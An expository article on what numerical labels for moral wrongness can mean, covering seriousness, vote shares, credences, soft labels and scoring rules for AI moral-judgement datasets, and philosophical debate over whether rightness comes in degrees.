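# Graded and Probabilistic Labels for Moral Wrongness

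## What can a number attached to a moral judgement mean?

Graded and probabilistic labels for moral wrongness record a moral judgement as a number instead of just "wrong" or "not wrong". The number can stand for how bad an act is, how many people condemn it, or how likely it is to be wrong. Moral philosophers use such numbers to compare wrongs and to reason about what to do when they doubt their own moral views. Psychologists collect them on rating scales. People who build datasets for artificial intelligence need them because they train and test models on the moral judgements of large groups, whose members disagree. In *Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models*, Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues reviewed 45 datasets for large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and found that most are vague about the assumptions about morality behind their labels.

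A figure such as 0.7 could mean that the act is fairly grave, that seven people in ten condemn it, or that one careful person thinks it more likely wrong than not. This vagueness matters because the three measures can differ widely for the same act.

### Four quantities

Murder, car theft and breaking a promise to have lunch are all wrong, but hardly anyone thinks they are equally serious. In *More Seriously Wrong, More Importantly Right*, Thomas Hurka (2019) ties the seriousness of a wrong to the responses it calls for: the more serious it is, the more guilt the wrongdoer should feel and, other things equal, the more blame and punishment the wrongdoer can deserve. Hurka concedes that no act is strictly more wrong than another, since an act is either permitted or it isn't. He compares wrongness to being over six feet tall. A man of six feet one and a man of six feet ten are both over six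 feet, but the second is over by much more, and seriousness corresponds to that amount. Ratings of blame measure seriousness only roughly, because blame also depends on motive. A sadistic killer, for example, may deserve more blame than someone who killed in excessive anger at an injustice.

A different number would measure how far an act is wrong as opposed to right. Such a number is unnecessary under the binary theory, which holds that any act with a deontic status (any standing as permitted or forbidden) is either right or wrong, never partly each. On the gradualist hypothesis, some acts are somewhat right and somewhat wrong, so a lie told to shield a friend might be wrong to degree 0.5. An act's degree of wrongness can vary independently of its seriousness. Breaking a lunch promise on a whim is a small matter but wholly wrong. A gradualist might judge that a commander who sacrifices one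 village to save another has done something half right, even though the act is about as serious as any can be.

The vote share is the fraction of judges who call an act wrong. Evans and Corichi (2026), in *What Do Americans Consider Immoral?*, report such shares for the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. They found that 90% of US adults call a married person's affair morally wrong, 47% say the same of having an abortion, and 4% say it of eating meat. These figures don't measure how wrong the respondents think each act is. The share for affairs would still be 90% if all of those respondents thought an affair was only a minor wrong. The share also depends on which answers the poll offers. Pew let people reply that a practice is "not a moral issue", and 54% chose that for eating meat, while 41% called it morally acceptable. A question that offered only "wrong" and "not wrong" would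 have counted both groups as "not wrong".

A credence is a person's or model's degree of belief that an act is wrong, on a scale from 0 to 1. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) imagine Alice, who could spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows every relevant fact about what the money would do, but she doesn't know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are, so she is unsure whether she must donate it. Her credence that buying the meal is wrong might be 0.4. The severity of that wrong would be a separate quantity, and rules for choosing under moral uncertainty often need both.

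One can measure a person's credence in a claim by asking what odds would tempt them to bet on it, with stakes in whatever they care about. Ridge (2018), in *Normative certitude for expressivists*, says philosophers broadly agree on this, though they dispute what a credence is. He distinguishes credence from importance and from robustness, which is how well a judgement would stand up to new information and reflection. Two people may both have a credence of 0.7 that white lies are permissible, but the judgement of the one who has thought about it for years may be more robust than that of the one who first considered it this morning. The three-way distinction comes from the philosopher Michael Smith, and Lenman (2003) sets out Smith's version in *Non-Cognitivism and the Dimensions of Evaluative Judgement*.

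Being torn is also different from being unsure. In an example Ridge takes from Stephen Schiffer, a person may hesitate to call a thinning head "bald" without supposing that some hidden fact about the hair would settle the question. Similarly, a convinced gradualist could be certain, with a credence of 1, that an act is half wrong.

### One average, opposite verdicts

Suppose that 20 judges rate two acts on a wrongness scale from 0 (not wrong at all) to 10. All 20 rate a white lie 2. For eating meat, 5 judges give a rating of 8 and 15 give a rating of 0. These figures are invented, and the split over meat is far wider than the one Pew found. Both acts have a mean rating of 2, since the mean for meat is (5 × 8 + 15 × 0) / 20 = 2. If every rating above 0 counts as a vote for "wrong", the vote share is 100% for the white lie and 25% for eating meat, so the majority calls the white lie wrong and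 eating meat not wrong.

Kinds of label differ in how much of this they preserve. A binary label has two values. When a dataset has many annotators (the people who supply its judgements), a binary label usually comes from majority voting, which *Perspectives in Play* (2025) describes as the most common method in traditional machine learning. Majority voting takes the most frequent answer as the label, codes it as 0 or 1, and discards the other votes. A graded label is a value on an ordered or continuous scale. Each judge's 2 or 8 is a graded label, and so is the mean.

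A soft label is a training or test target that records the share of judges who chose each answer. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) gives an example from hate speech research in which three crowdworkers labelled each post, so two votes for "hate speech" and one for "offensive" become 0.67 and 0.33. With three judges only a few values are possible, so 0.67 is a rough estimate of the share of a large group who would choose "hate speech". Rating scales can also yield soft labels. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025) organised a competition on learning from disagreement. In *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, they turned four sarcasm ratings of 1, 3, 1 and 2 into a distribution with half its weight on 1 and a quarter each on 2 and 3.

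| Label | White lie | Eating meat | What drops out |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ratings, with names | twenty 2s | five 8s, fifteen 0s | nothing |
| Soft label over the scale | 100% at 2 | 75% at 0, 25% at 8 | who gave which rating |
| Mean rating | 2 | 2 | the disagreement |
| Soft label, wrong or not (vote share) | 100% wrong | 25% wrong | how wrong |
| Majority label | wrong | not wrong | how wrong, and the minority |

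A mean rating can easily mislead a dataset builder because it looks more informative than a binary label but hides disagreement among raters, such as disagreement about eating meat. Means are still a common choice. *MM-SCALE* (2026), a benchmark for AI models that take both images and text as input, includes a task in which the model rates an action's acceptability from 1 to 5 and the correct answer is the mean human rating. A mean of 3 could come from every rater choosing 3 or from an even split between 1 and 5. *MM-SCALE* treats this task as a preliminary check and gives more weight to other tasks.

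Weighting votes by intensity doesn't necessarily help. *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026) compares soft labels that count all votes equally with soft labels that weight them by intensity. For the 20 judges, the simplest weighting would multiply each vote by its rating divided by ten. Both acts would then get 0.2, so they would tie, as their means did. Keeping the share and the strength as separate numbers avoids this.

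Another problem with the tie is that it may be an accident of how the scale is numbered. MacAskill and colleagues distinguish ordinal scales, which only rank items, from interval scales, on which the sizes of the gaps are also meaningful, and ratio scales, which also have a true zero. Averaging ratings makes sense only if the gaps between them are meaningful. If the judges' ratings are merely ordinal, any relabelling that preserves their order is as good as the original. Squaring every rating changes the means to 4 for the white lie and 16 for meat. Taking square roots instead changes them to about 1.41 and 0.71, so the white lie has the higher mean.

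Vote shares avoid that difficulty, but someone has to decide where "wrong" begins. If the cutoff had been at 3, the white lie's share would have fallen from 100% to 0% while meat's stayed at 25%, and both majority labels would have been "not wrong". Annotators also disagree, and someone must choose how to combine their labels, which is why Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, count labelling among the collective decisions in AI development.

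One person's uncertainty can also produce a mean of 2. If someone has a credence of 0.25 that eating meat is a wrong of seriousness 8, and a credence of 0.75 that it is not wrong, the expected seriousness is 0.25 × 8 = 2. The same figure could therefore come from twenty people who agree that an act is a minor wrong, a group in which a quarter are appalled, or a single person in doubt.

### Scoring a probability

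When a label is the share of judges who call an act wrong, a model can predict that share, and researchers need a way to measure the prediction's accuracy. Counting correct verdicts doesn't measure how close the prediction is to the share. If 70% of judges call an act wrong, a model that puts the probability of "wrong" at 0.70 and a model that puts it at 0.99 both pick the majority label, so both count as correct.

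Cross-entropy tells them apart. For each judge, take the probability that the model gave to that judge's answer, and charge a penalty equal to minus its natural logarithm. The penalty is zero for a probability of 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. The cross-entropy is the average penalty. If *p* is the share of judges who say "wrong" and *q* is the model's probability, then

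cross-entropy = −[*p* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*)].

At *q* = 0.70, the log loss is about 0.36 for each of the 70% who say "wrong" and about 1.20 for each of the 30% who disagree, for an average of about 0.61. At *q* = 0.99, the loss falls to 0.01 for each person in the majority but rises to 4.61 for each person who disagrees, and the average is about 1.39. This is about twice the average loss of 0.69 from predicting 0.50.

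A lower cross-entropy is better, and it is lowest when *q* equals *p*. (Setting the derivative to zero gives *p*/*q* = (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*), which holds only there.) When judges disagree, this minimum is above zero. It is 0.61 for a 70/30 split, so a cross-entropy means little without knowing how divided the judges were. Some researchers subtract the minimum and report the remainder, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for the first model and about 0.78 for the second.

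All of this assumes that the target is the soft label. If the target is the majority label instead, *p* becomes 1 and the ranking reverses, with a loss of 0.36 for the prediction of 0.70 and 0.01 for the prediction of 0.99. Training on majority labels therefore rewards near-certainty about acts on which three judges in ten dissent. Soft labels fix this, and so does sampling judges' votes. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) shows that drawing one judge's vote at random for each pass through the training data has the same expected objective as cross-entropy on the soft label.

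Cross-entropy does not depend on how far apart two answers lie on a scale. Leonardelli and colleagues replaced it in their competition, partly because earlier work had found that it behaves in counterintuitive ways. For ratings they used the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average shift, in scale points, that turns one distribution into the other. To turn the white lie's ratings into those for meat, 15 judges' ratings must move down by 2 points and 5 must move up by 6. The distance is therefore 3 points, even though the two means are equal.

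Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster says "70% chance of rain" on a hundred days, it should rain on about seventy of them. To check a model, researchers usually sort its predictions into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the fraction of correct answers. For moral judgements, it is hard to say what counts as correct. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022) examines what happens when the majority label is treated as the correct answer. Suppose judges split 70/30 on each of a hundred acts, and a model gives the majority label a probability of 0.70 every time. The model has described the judges perfectly, but because its accuracy against the majority label is 100% and its confidence is 70%, it is scored as miscalibrated by 30 points. A model that says 0.99 is off by only one point.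 The fault is in the measure, and it is sensible to state which event a probability refers to: that a randomly chosen judge will condemn the act, that most judges will, or that the act is wrong.

### What people judge and what is wrong

The last of those events differs in kind from the others. Descriptive ethics studies what people judge to be right or wrong and why, without asking whether those judgements are correct. Normative ethics asks what actually makes an act right or wrong. Clausen and colleagues find the two conflated in many AI datasets. Their main example is ETHICS, a dataset on which many later ones build. Its creators meant it to embody moral theories such as utilitarianism (which evaluates acts by their effects on wellbeing) and deontology (which evaluates them by duties and rules), but they had anonymous crowdworkers write much of it. A model that matches such labels agrees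 with the crowdworkers, so Clausen and colleagues would call its score "agreement" instead of "accuracy". They also distinguish uncertainty caused by conflict between people from uncertainty caused by conflict between moral theories.

The votes might still be evidence about what is wrong. The classic argument for this is the jury theorem, which goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in the eighteenth century. Dietrich and Spiekermann state its two premises roughly as follows: the voters vote independently of one another, and each is more likely to vote for the correct alternative than for the incorrect one. If both hold, a larger group is more likely than a smaller one to reach the right answer by majority, and a huge group is almost certain to.

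A vote share is evidence about whether an act is wrong only given an assumption about the judges, and even then the resulting credence can be far from the share. Five of the 20 judges say that eating meat is wrong and 15 say that it is not, so the share for "wrong" is 25%. If we start with even odds, and assume that each judge independently gets such questions right with probability *r*, whichever answer is true, then five votes on each side cancel and the remaining ten multiply the odds on "wrong" by (1 − *r*)/*r* ten times. If *r* is 0.6, the odds are about 1 to 58, and the probability that eating meat is wrong is about 2%. If *r* is 0.5, the votes are not evidence either way and the probability stays at 50%. If *r* is 0.4, because the judges share a bias that makes them wrong more often than right, the probability is about 98%. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) makes the same objection to AI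 researchers who treat the proportion of annotators behind an answer as the probability that the answer is correct. When mistakes are random noise, the majority is more reliable than its share suggests, but mistakes are random noise only in some domains.

Moral judgements seem unlikely to meet the premises of Condorcet's jury theorem, which are that voters judge independently and that each is more likely to be right than wrong. Dietrich and Spiekermann reject the independence premise even for ordinary elections, because it would make large democracies practically infallible. People who grew up with the same customs and religious teaching can easily be wrong together, in which case further votes add little evidence. The competence premise is also doubtful. *Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad* (Evans, Lesage and colleagues, 2026) reports that 5% of adults in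 Germany and in Sweden call homosexuality morally unacceptable, against 96% in Nigeria. If its moral status is the same everywhere, most people in at least one of these countries are mistaken, and the percentages don't show which. A relativist, who holds that wrongness depends on a society's own standards, would deny the conflict, but the survey doesn't establish that moral theory. Opinion also changes within a country. In Kenya, 59% of adults called divorce morally unacceptable in 2013 and 30% did in 2025, enough to change a majority label from "wrong" to "not wrong".

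## Do right and wrong themselves come in degrees?

Suppose a poll splits evenly over whether an act is wrong. The act might be either right or wrong, with half the public mistaken. Most moral theories rule out a third possibility, that the act is half right and half wrong, in which case a label of 0.5 would describe the act itself as well as the split in opinion.

In *Ethics in the Gray Area* (2023), the philosopher Martin Peterson wants to replace the binary theory with the gradualist hypothesis. He grants that the binary theory allows for choices that may not be moral choices, such as which hand to open a door with, and for dilemmas in which every option is wrong.

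Many consequentialists, who judge acts by their consequences alone, accept the binary theory. They call an act right if no available alternative has better consequences, and wrong otherwise. This definition works even when nobody can say which of two outcomes is better, because it requires only that no alternative be better. W. D. Ross also held a binary theory, but he based it on several *prima facie* duties (duties that hold other things being equal), such as keeping promises and not harming others. These duties can conflict. On his view, an act is right if it is fitting in light of all the duties that apply, and wrong otherwise.

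### How serious is a wrong?

Hurka imagines someone who ought to save ten people from drowning but saves only six, to avoid missing the start of a television show. A binary theorist calls this wrong. Saving nobody would also have been wrong, but it would surely have been much worse. Hurka keeps the binary verdict and adds a separate measure of how serious the wrong is.

He considers two ways of measuring it. The "absolute strength" of a wrong is the strength of the duty that the act violates. The "gap" is that strength minus the strength of any duty that the act fulfils, so the person who saved six has a gap of four lives. The two measures can rank acts in opposite orders. If act X violates a duty of strength 10 and fulfils one of strength 6, and act Y violates a duty of strength 6 and fulfils one of strength 1, then X is the more serious wrong by absolute strength (10 against 6) but the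 less serious by the gap (4 against 5).

Hurka prefers the gap for failures to do good, because absolute strength gives the rescuer no credit for the six. He leans towards a mixture for acts such as killing. Suppose killing an innocent person is permissible only if it saves at least twenty others, and a doctor kills one to save five. By absolute strength, this is as serious as failing to save twenty people. By the gap, it is as serious as failing to save fifteen, and if the two measures count equally, the figure is seventeen and a half. Hurka admits this is untidy and that other people may not share the intuitions behind it. But anyone who rates how serious such a wrong is has to choose how much the five survivors count, if at all, even if they don't notice the choice.

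Some theories leave little room for graded ratings of wrongness. Diogenes Laertius reports that some Stoics thought all moral mistakes equal. Under one of Kant's tests, an act is wrong if a world in which everyone acted on the same principle would be self-contradictory. Such a world is either self-contradictory or not, so on a straightforward reading a lying promise to have lunch is as seriously wrong as murder. Hurka counts this against the theory.

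### Better and worse without right and wrong

In *The Scalar Approach to Utilitarianism*, Norcross (2006) proposes judging acts as better or worse by degrees, without also classifying them as right or wrong. As a utilitarian, he thinks what matters about an act is how much good it does compared with the alternatives. That is a matter of degree, so he asks why utilitarians sort acts into just two classes.

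Norcross's main example is charity. Suppose that people ought to give 10% of their income. Smith is torn between giving 9% and 10%, and Jones between 11% and 12%, and in each case the higher figure means another $5,000 for people in need. On the usual view, Smith is choosing between a wrong act and a right one, while Jones is choosing between two acts that go beyond duty. Norcross argues that a utilitarian would try as hard to persuade Jones to give the higher amount as to persuade Smith, since the extra money does the same good.

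If the line between right and wrong mattered in itself, it should be able to outweigh a small difference in the good done. Norcross imagines that giving at least $10,000 is right and giving less is wrong. Smith is deciding whether to give $10,000 or $9,000, and Jones whether to give $9,000 or $7,999. Only Smith is choosing between right and wrong, but the difference between Jones's options is one dollar larger. Norcross thinks no utilitarian would consider it more important to persuade Smith to give the larger amount than to persuade Jones.

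Most utilitarians put the threshold at the very top, so that only the best available act is right. Norcross thinks this is arbitrary, just as a 10% threshold would be. In a race, we treat the difference between first and second place as very important, but we also give medals to the top three, and we could have drawn the line elsewhere.

Norcross concludes that utilitarians should rank the options and say how much better one is than another, and that there are no moral facts beyond these. On his view, saving ten people from drowning is better than saving six, and saving six is much better than saving none, but there is no further fact that saving six is wrong. He thinks these comparisons can still guide people, because if one act is better than another, that is a reason to prefer it, and the reason is stronger when the difference is bigger. He also allows that a society might do well to keep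 talking about right and wrong for practical purposes.

Norcross aims the argument at people who already accept consequentialism. He grants that someone who believes in a duty to keep promises has a natural place to draw a line between right and wrong, since an act either keeps the promise or doesn't. Sinhababu (2018), in *Scalar Consequentialism the Right Way*, disagrees with him about the vocabulary, keeping the words "right" and "wrong" and holding that both vary on a continuous scale. Kagan (2025), in *Is Norcross Right about Right?*, objects that Norcross's later book, *Morality by Degrees*, is inconsistent because most of it rejects all claims about rightness, but in places Norcross recommends an account on which rightness varies with context.

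Raters can therefore score an act only relative to its alternatives. Saving six people is splendid if six was the most the person could save, but poor if she could easily have saved ten. A rater who sees only "She saved six people" has to guess how many she could have saved.

### More right than what?

Ted Lockhart proposed in 2000 that there are degrees between right and wrong. He thought the idea would suit followers of Ross, though Ross himself would not have accepted it, because one act may accord with more *prima facie* duties than another, and a person can fulfil a duty such as helping others to a greater or lesser extent. On Lockhart's definition, one act is more right than another, for a given person in a given situation, if it would be right and the other wrong if they were the only two options. For example, someone who could save only six people or none ought to save six, and someone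 who could save only ten or six ought to save ten. Saving ten is therefore the most right, followed by saving six and then saving none.

The definition therefore builds degrees out of binary verdicts on pairs. Brown (2016), in *The rightest theory of degrees of rightness*, objects that it cannot compare acts in different situations. Using a phone in a cinema may be wrong, but it is surely less wrong than using one while driving a heavy lorry on a motorway and causing a major accident. Nobody faces a choice between those two acts, so Lockhart's definition doesn't rank them. This seriously limits its use for graded labels, because people who rate unrelated scenarios on one scale make such comparisons. The definition also yields only an order, so it doesn't settle whether six is closer to ten or to none.

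In Brown's own view, "right" is binary, but the comparison "more right than" comes in degrees. If someone could bring about one, two or three units of some good, bringing about three is right and the other two acts are wrong, but bringing about two is more right than bringing about one. Peterson points out that this resembles John Stuart Mill's sentence that acts are right "in proportion as they tend to promote happiness". Read literally, Mill's sentence implies that producing two units when three were possible is right to degree 2/3. Peterson doubts that Mill meant it literally, since Mill never uses the idea again.

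Hurka regards much of this as a difference in wording. In a footnote he argues that "more right", as Lockhart, Brown and Peterson use it, means the same as his "less seriously wrong", because it ranks acts that all fall short of being right. That seems fair for Brown's example, where three units is the right choice and the other acts fall short of it by different amounts. It fits Peterson less well, because the cases that interest him most have no right act.

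### Somewhat right and somewhat wrong

Peterson divides the gradualist hypothesis into two claims. The semantic claim is that our moral language includes, and should include, concepts such as "somewhat right" and "a bit wrong". The normative claim is that some acts fit those concepts. One could accept the first claim and reject the second, just as one can understand the word "unicorn" without believing that unicorns exist.

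He also distinguishes the hypothesis from the point that something can be partly good and partly bad. For example, *The Magic Flute* has great music and, in his view, a weak libretto. A binary theorist can accept that such mixed cases exist and still hold that an act is right as long as no alternative is better overall. Gradualism also does not require right to shade vaguely into wrong, since the grey area between them could have sharp edges.

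Peterson, in *The Dimensions of Consequentialism* (2013), had already developed a theory on which many acts are in the grey area. Suppose someone must choose between a world in which Alice has 100 units of wellbeing and Bob has 50, and a world in which each has 60. A utilitarian picks the first, which has more total wellbeing (150 units against 120), and many egalitarians pick the second, which is more equal. One could also decide how much wellbeing a given amount of equality is worth, and then choose the act with the highest combined total. Peterson calls all such theories one-dimensional, because in the end a single quantity determines what is right.

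In Peterson's multidimensional consequentialism, wellbeing and equality each bear directly on whether an act is right, and they cannot be combined into one quantity because there is no precise exchange rate between them. Bringing about the first world is right with respect to wellbeing, and bringing about the second is right with respect to equality. Neither consideration trumps the other, so Peterson concludes that both acts are literally a little bit right and a little bit wrong.

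The degrees are easier to see with a third option. Act A produces the most wellbeing but does badly on equality, and act C does the reverse. Act B does quite well on both but isn't the best on either. A utilitarian would call only A right, while someone who cared only about equality would call only C right. On Peterson's theory, all three are somewhat right and somewhat wrong. B might be right to degree 0.9, and A and C to about 0.5.

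On this theory, an act is entirely right only if it is the best available in every respect that matters. If B were replaced by an option with both the most wellbeing and the most equality of any available, that option would be right to degree 1, even if it gave Alice and Bob less than it might have in some other situation. The degree therefore doesn't measure how much good an act does.

Peterson offers the figures 0.9 and 0.5 as rough illustrations. It is hard to see how anyone could make them exact. That would mean saying how far B's good performance on both counts makes up for its not being best on either, which seems to require something like the exchange rate that the theory rejects.

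The requirement to be best in every respect also has some odd results. Douglas Portmore, another consequentialist, constructed a case with three options:

| Option | Alice's wellbeing | Bob's wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000,000 | −100 |
| Second | 999,999 | 999,997 |
| Third | 1 | 1 |

Portmore's intuition is that the second option is entirely right. Peterson's view implies that it is somewhat wrong, because the third option is more equal and the first is very slightly better for Alice. Peterson could assign it a degree of rightness extremely close to 1, but not 1 itself. Portmore adds that he has no intuitions about acts being "somewhat permissible", so he can't use such intuitions to test the theory.

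Frances Howard-Snyder accepts that rightness could come in degrees, but objects to the idea that a person can do their best and still do something partly wrong. She argues that a professor who gives a student a B ought to be able to explain how the student could have earned an A. Peterson answers that some students could not have earned an A, given their knowledge and ability, and that this is no reason to lower the standard for them. Similarly, an agent in a genuine dilemma may have no option that is entirely right. This answer requires Peterson to give up the principle that "ought" implies "can", at least in some cases, and many of his opponents would rather deny that genuine dilemmas exist.

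### What people say when asked

Peterson also argues for gradualism from the way people talk. If the great majority of competent speakers persistently and sincerely talk as though right and wrong come in degrees, he reasons, that is strong evidence that the meanings of the words allow for degrees. Linguists can often work out a word's meaning from large collections of text, but phrases such as "somewhat right and somewhat wrong" are too rare for that, so Peterson used surveys.

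He gave online questionnaires to engineering ethics students at Texas A&M University (715 in 2019 and 578 in 2020) and to 182 US citizens who had voted in the 2016 election. In one task, respondents rated how strongly they agreed that various things come in degrees, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Their mean ratings were as follows.

| What comes in degrees | Students, 2019 | Students, 2020 | Voters |
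|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 5.9 | 5.7 | 6.2 |
| Moral rightness and wrongness | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Scientific evidence | 4.2 | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Truth in mathematics | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.2 |

Respondents' answers about morality were close to their answers about colour and far from their answers about mathematics. The difference between morality and colour was statistically significant only among the voters. Peterson also checked whether people were just reporting that morality is controversial. Respondents thought there was more disagreement about morality than about mathematics, but they also thought that rightness comes in degrees even where there is no disagreement.

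The moral statement combined three claims, though: that rightness and wrongness come in degrees, that the boundary between them is not always sharp, and that some acts are somewhat right and somewhat wrong. A respondent who thought murder is worse than theft, and that some cases are hard to classify, could easily have answered 5 or 6 without believing the third claim.

Participants also completed a sentence about lying when a lie would have the best consequences. Most people in each group chose the gradualist ending, that such a lie is sometimes right to some degree but also wrong to some degree. The share was 88.2% among the 2019 students, 75.0% among the 2020 students and 58.9% among the voters. Peterson thinks it fell because the number of endings rose from four to five to six. In 2020, one ending expressed Hurka's view that wrongs differ in seriousness, and only 5.8% chose it.

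The 2019 students also judged particular acts as right, wrong, "right to some degree, but also wrong to some degree", or impossible to assess morally. 91.3% said it was wrong for John to lie about his qualifications and get a job he can't do, and only 6.0% gave the third, gradualist answer. More students gave the gradualist answer for these acts: 71.5% for an airline captain who conceals an engine malfunction from the passengers to prevent panic; 69.3% for Adam, who breaks the speed limit to get his wife to hospital when she is in severe pain but not in danger; 62.9% for Josh, who praises a colleague's webpage although he dislikes it; and 43.0% for Miriam, who speeds because she might miss a flight.

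Across these tasks, Peterson found that only 4% of the 2019 students never treated right and wrong as matters of degree. The other 96% gave at least one gradualist answer, but they did not necessarily answer that way most of the time.

Seeing "right to some degree" on a list may make people more inclined to use it, so Peterson designed a task without such wording. He used the six acts above and added a seventh, in which a graduate does unpaid volunteer work. One of the original six, which 74.9% had called right, has Jared spending an evening helping a colleague with a new task. Students rated how similar the moral properties of two acts were, from 0 (very similar) to 6 (very dissimilar). Each student rated four pairs, which gave 2,830 ratings.

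He then analysed the ratings with multidimensional scaling, which places the acts on a map so that the distances between them match the rated dissimilarities as closely as possible. John's lie ended up on one side, the helpful colleague and the volunteer on the other, and the captain, Adam, Josh and Miriam in between. Peterson argues that if people thought of right and wrong as binary, the acts would have formed two clusters along a single line.

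But that prediction doesn't follow from the binary theory if wrongs can differ in seriousness. Someone could think that John and Josh both acted wrongly and still find Josh's polite lie about a webpage more like helping a colleague than like fraud. Acts would then spread out across the map even though each was simply right or wrong.

### Does usage settle the meaning?

Peterson himself considers the possibility that "right" and "wrong" work like "hot" and "cold". Some cold things are colder than others, but nothing is a bit hot and a bit cold. He concedes that the similarity ratings don't rule this out, but replies that people who thought this way would not have chosen "right to some degree, but also wrong to some degree" for the captain or for Adam. The case against the hot-and-cold reading therefore rests on the worded answers, which are the most open to suggestion.

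The survey of voters shows how much the answers depend on whether people choose from a list or write their own. In one story, set during the Covid-19 pandemic, Anouska gets her reluctant 80-year-old father to agree to be vaccinated by pressuring him, exaggerating the benefits and playing down some of the less severe side effects. Of 95 people who chose from a list of answers, 46.5% picked the gradualist one. Of another 87 people who wrote a few sentences of their own, 16.1% reached a gradualist conclusion, such as "It's a little right and a little wrong".

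Answers without a clear verdict explain part of this gap. Among the people who wrote freely, 29.0% gave answers that were ambiguous or didn't amount to an overall verdict, while only 4% of those who chose from a list said they needed more information. Without these answers, the gradualist shares are about 23% and 48%, so the list still roughly doubles the rate.

Peterson suggests the list may have helped people express a view they already held but had not put into words. He calls this the Socratic midwifery effect, after Socrates' claim to help others give birth to their ideas. To test it, he reworded the answers to three of the earlier stories. The new answers mentioned reasons both for and against the act, then gave a verdict "on balance". One such verdict was that the act was a bit right but also a bit wrong. If people had a half-formed gradualist view, more of them should have chosen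 it when it was stated more clearly.

| Story | Gradualist answers, original wording | Gradualist answers, new wording |
|---|---|---|
| John lies to get a job | 10.5% | 27.6% |
| Adam speeds to the hospital | 49.5% | 12.6% |
| The captain lies to passengers | 55.8% | 19.5% |

The share rose for John's lie but fell by well over half for the other two. Peterson says he has no obvious explanation for this.

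The two falls would make sense if many people had been using "wrong to some degree" to mean that there were reasons against the act. Once the wording acknowledged those reasons, they no longer needed the gradualist answer to make that point and could give a plain verdict. This explanation fits the rise for John's lie less well. Perhaps the suggestion that there were reasons in his favour prompted people to look for some.

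Peterson discusses another rival reading close to this one, on which an act can be right in one respect and wrong in another but still be simply right, all things considered. Adam's driving is right in that it helps his wife and wrong in that it breaks the speed limit. Peterson doubts that respondents had this in mind. If they had, he argues, more of them would have answered "I don't know" or "not possible to assess" to the question about lying, because they couldn't have told whether it concerned the whole act or one aspect of it, but very few gave those answers. He adds that people agreed that morality comes in degrees about as strongly as they agreed that colours do, and colours themselves come in degrees.

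Neither reply is very convincing. Someone who thinks a useful lie is right in one way and wrong in another could naturally pick "right to some degree, but also wrong to some degree", since it was the only answer that mentioned both. The comparison with colour depends on the statement that combined three claims.

The surveys show that people readily accept gradualist wording and that some produce it unprompted. They don't establish Peterson's premise that the great majority persistently talk this way. He concludes only that gradualism fits the findings better than the alternatives he has considered, and he accepts that other views might fit equally well.

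A binary theorist could also accept the survey findings and reply that "right" and "wrong" are technical terms in moral theory, as "heat" is in physics. Peterson answers that physicists redefine words to draw finer distinctions, whereas a binary concept draws coarser ones. Surveys of usage bear only on the semantic half of gradualism, because even if everyone spoke of acts as half right, showing that any act is half right would take a moral argument.

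### The argument from conflicting reasons

Peterson's moral argument begins with conflicts in which there are strong reasons on both sides, such as Sartre's story of a man who must choose between joining the French resistance and looking after his mother. Peterson thinks some reasons, which he calls verdictive, affect whether an act is right no matter what other reasons there are. Even if joining the resistance would do more good, the mother's need still counts in full. He argues that a verdict should reflect all the reasons that bear on it, and that calling the better-supported option simply "right" reflects only the reasons for it. He concludes that each option is somewhat right and somewhat wrong.

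Peterson compares binary verdicts to a mistake about lotteries. In a lottery with 10,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 0.0001 probability of winning. Someone who concludes that a particular ticket won't win has rounded that probability down to zero, and if they do this for every ticket, they will believe that no ticket wins. Peterson thinks that calling an act simply right, despite weighty reasons against it, is the same kind of unwarranted leap.

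Several critics reply that a binary theorist need not ignore any moral consideration. Thomas Schmidt would keep the binary verdict and list the conflicting considerations next to it: B is right, A and C are wrong, and B falls short on both wellbeing and equality. Crisp (2016), in *Rightness, parsimony, and consequentialism*, defends the standard view against the charge that it involves such "deontic leaps". In his view, the binary theorist gives equality its full weight in reaching the verdict and still recognizes it afterwards. The verdict need not restate every consideration behind it. Andrić and Tanyi (2015), in *Multi-dimensional consequentialism and degrees of rightness*, likewise argue that a theory with binary verdicts can keep every moral consideration visible in its final analysis.

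Peterson answers Schmidt by comparing B with an option that is best for both wellbeing and equality. Schmidt would call both options right, so the moral difference between them appears only in the accompanying notes. Peterson finds this unsatisfactory because the notes have no effect on what the agent does, and Schmidt agrees that they play no part in the decision after the verdict is reached. Peterson compares this to someone who fully believes that it won't rain, despite having noted some evidence that it will. If that person takes an umbrella, they seem to partly believe that it will rain.

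Ross's theory suggests that the notes could affect later behaviour. If I rightly break a promise to one person to give another a much larger benefit, I may owe the first person an apology or compensation that I wouldn't owe if I had made no promise. The outweighed reason still affects what I ought to do next, even though breaking the promise was simply right.

Aleksander Domosławski illustrates the point with two rescues. In one, an agent can save a drowning child and there is no reason not to. In the other, saving the child involves using somebody as a means, which is a weak reason against it. A binary theorist calls both rescues right, while Peterson would call the first entirely right and the second right to degree 0.99, say. Domosławski replies that the binary theorist can describe the difference just as well by mentioning the reason against the second rescue. The difference can also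 affect behaviour, because an agent who could save a child in either way ought to choose the way that doesn't use anyone. This comparison is much like Lockhart's method of ranking two acts by asking which would be right if they were the only options, except that Domosławski applies it to acts from separate situations.

In 2025 Peterson extended his case beyond consequentialism to "Dutilitarianism", a compromise on which rightness depends on both consequences and duties. He argued that anyone who believes in it ought to accept that right and wrong come in degrees. Seidel (2026) calls this the "Conditional Rescue Claim". The question of what the degrees add arises here too, since someone who accepts the compromise could instead call an act simply right or wrong and list the duties or losses that count against that verdict.

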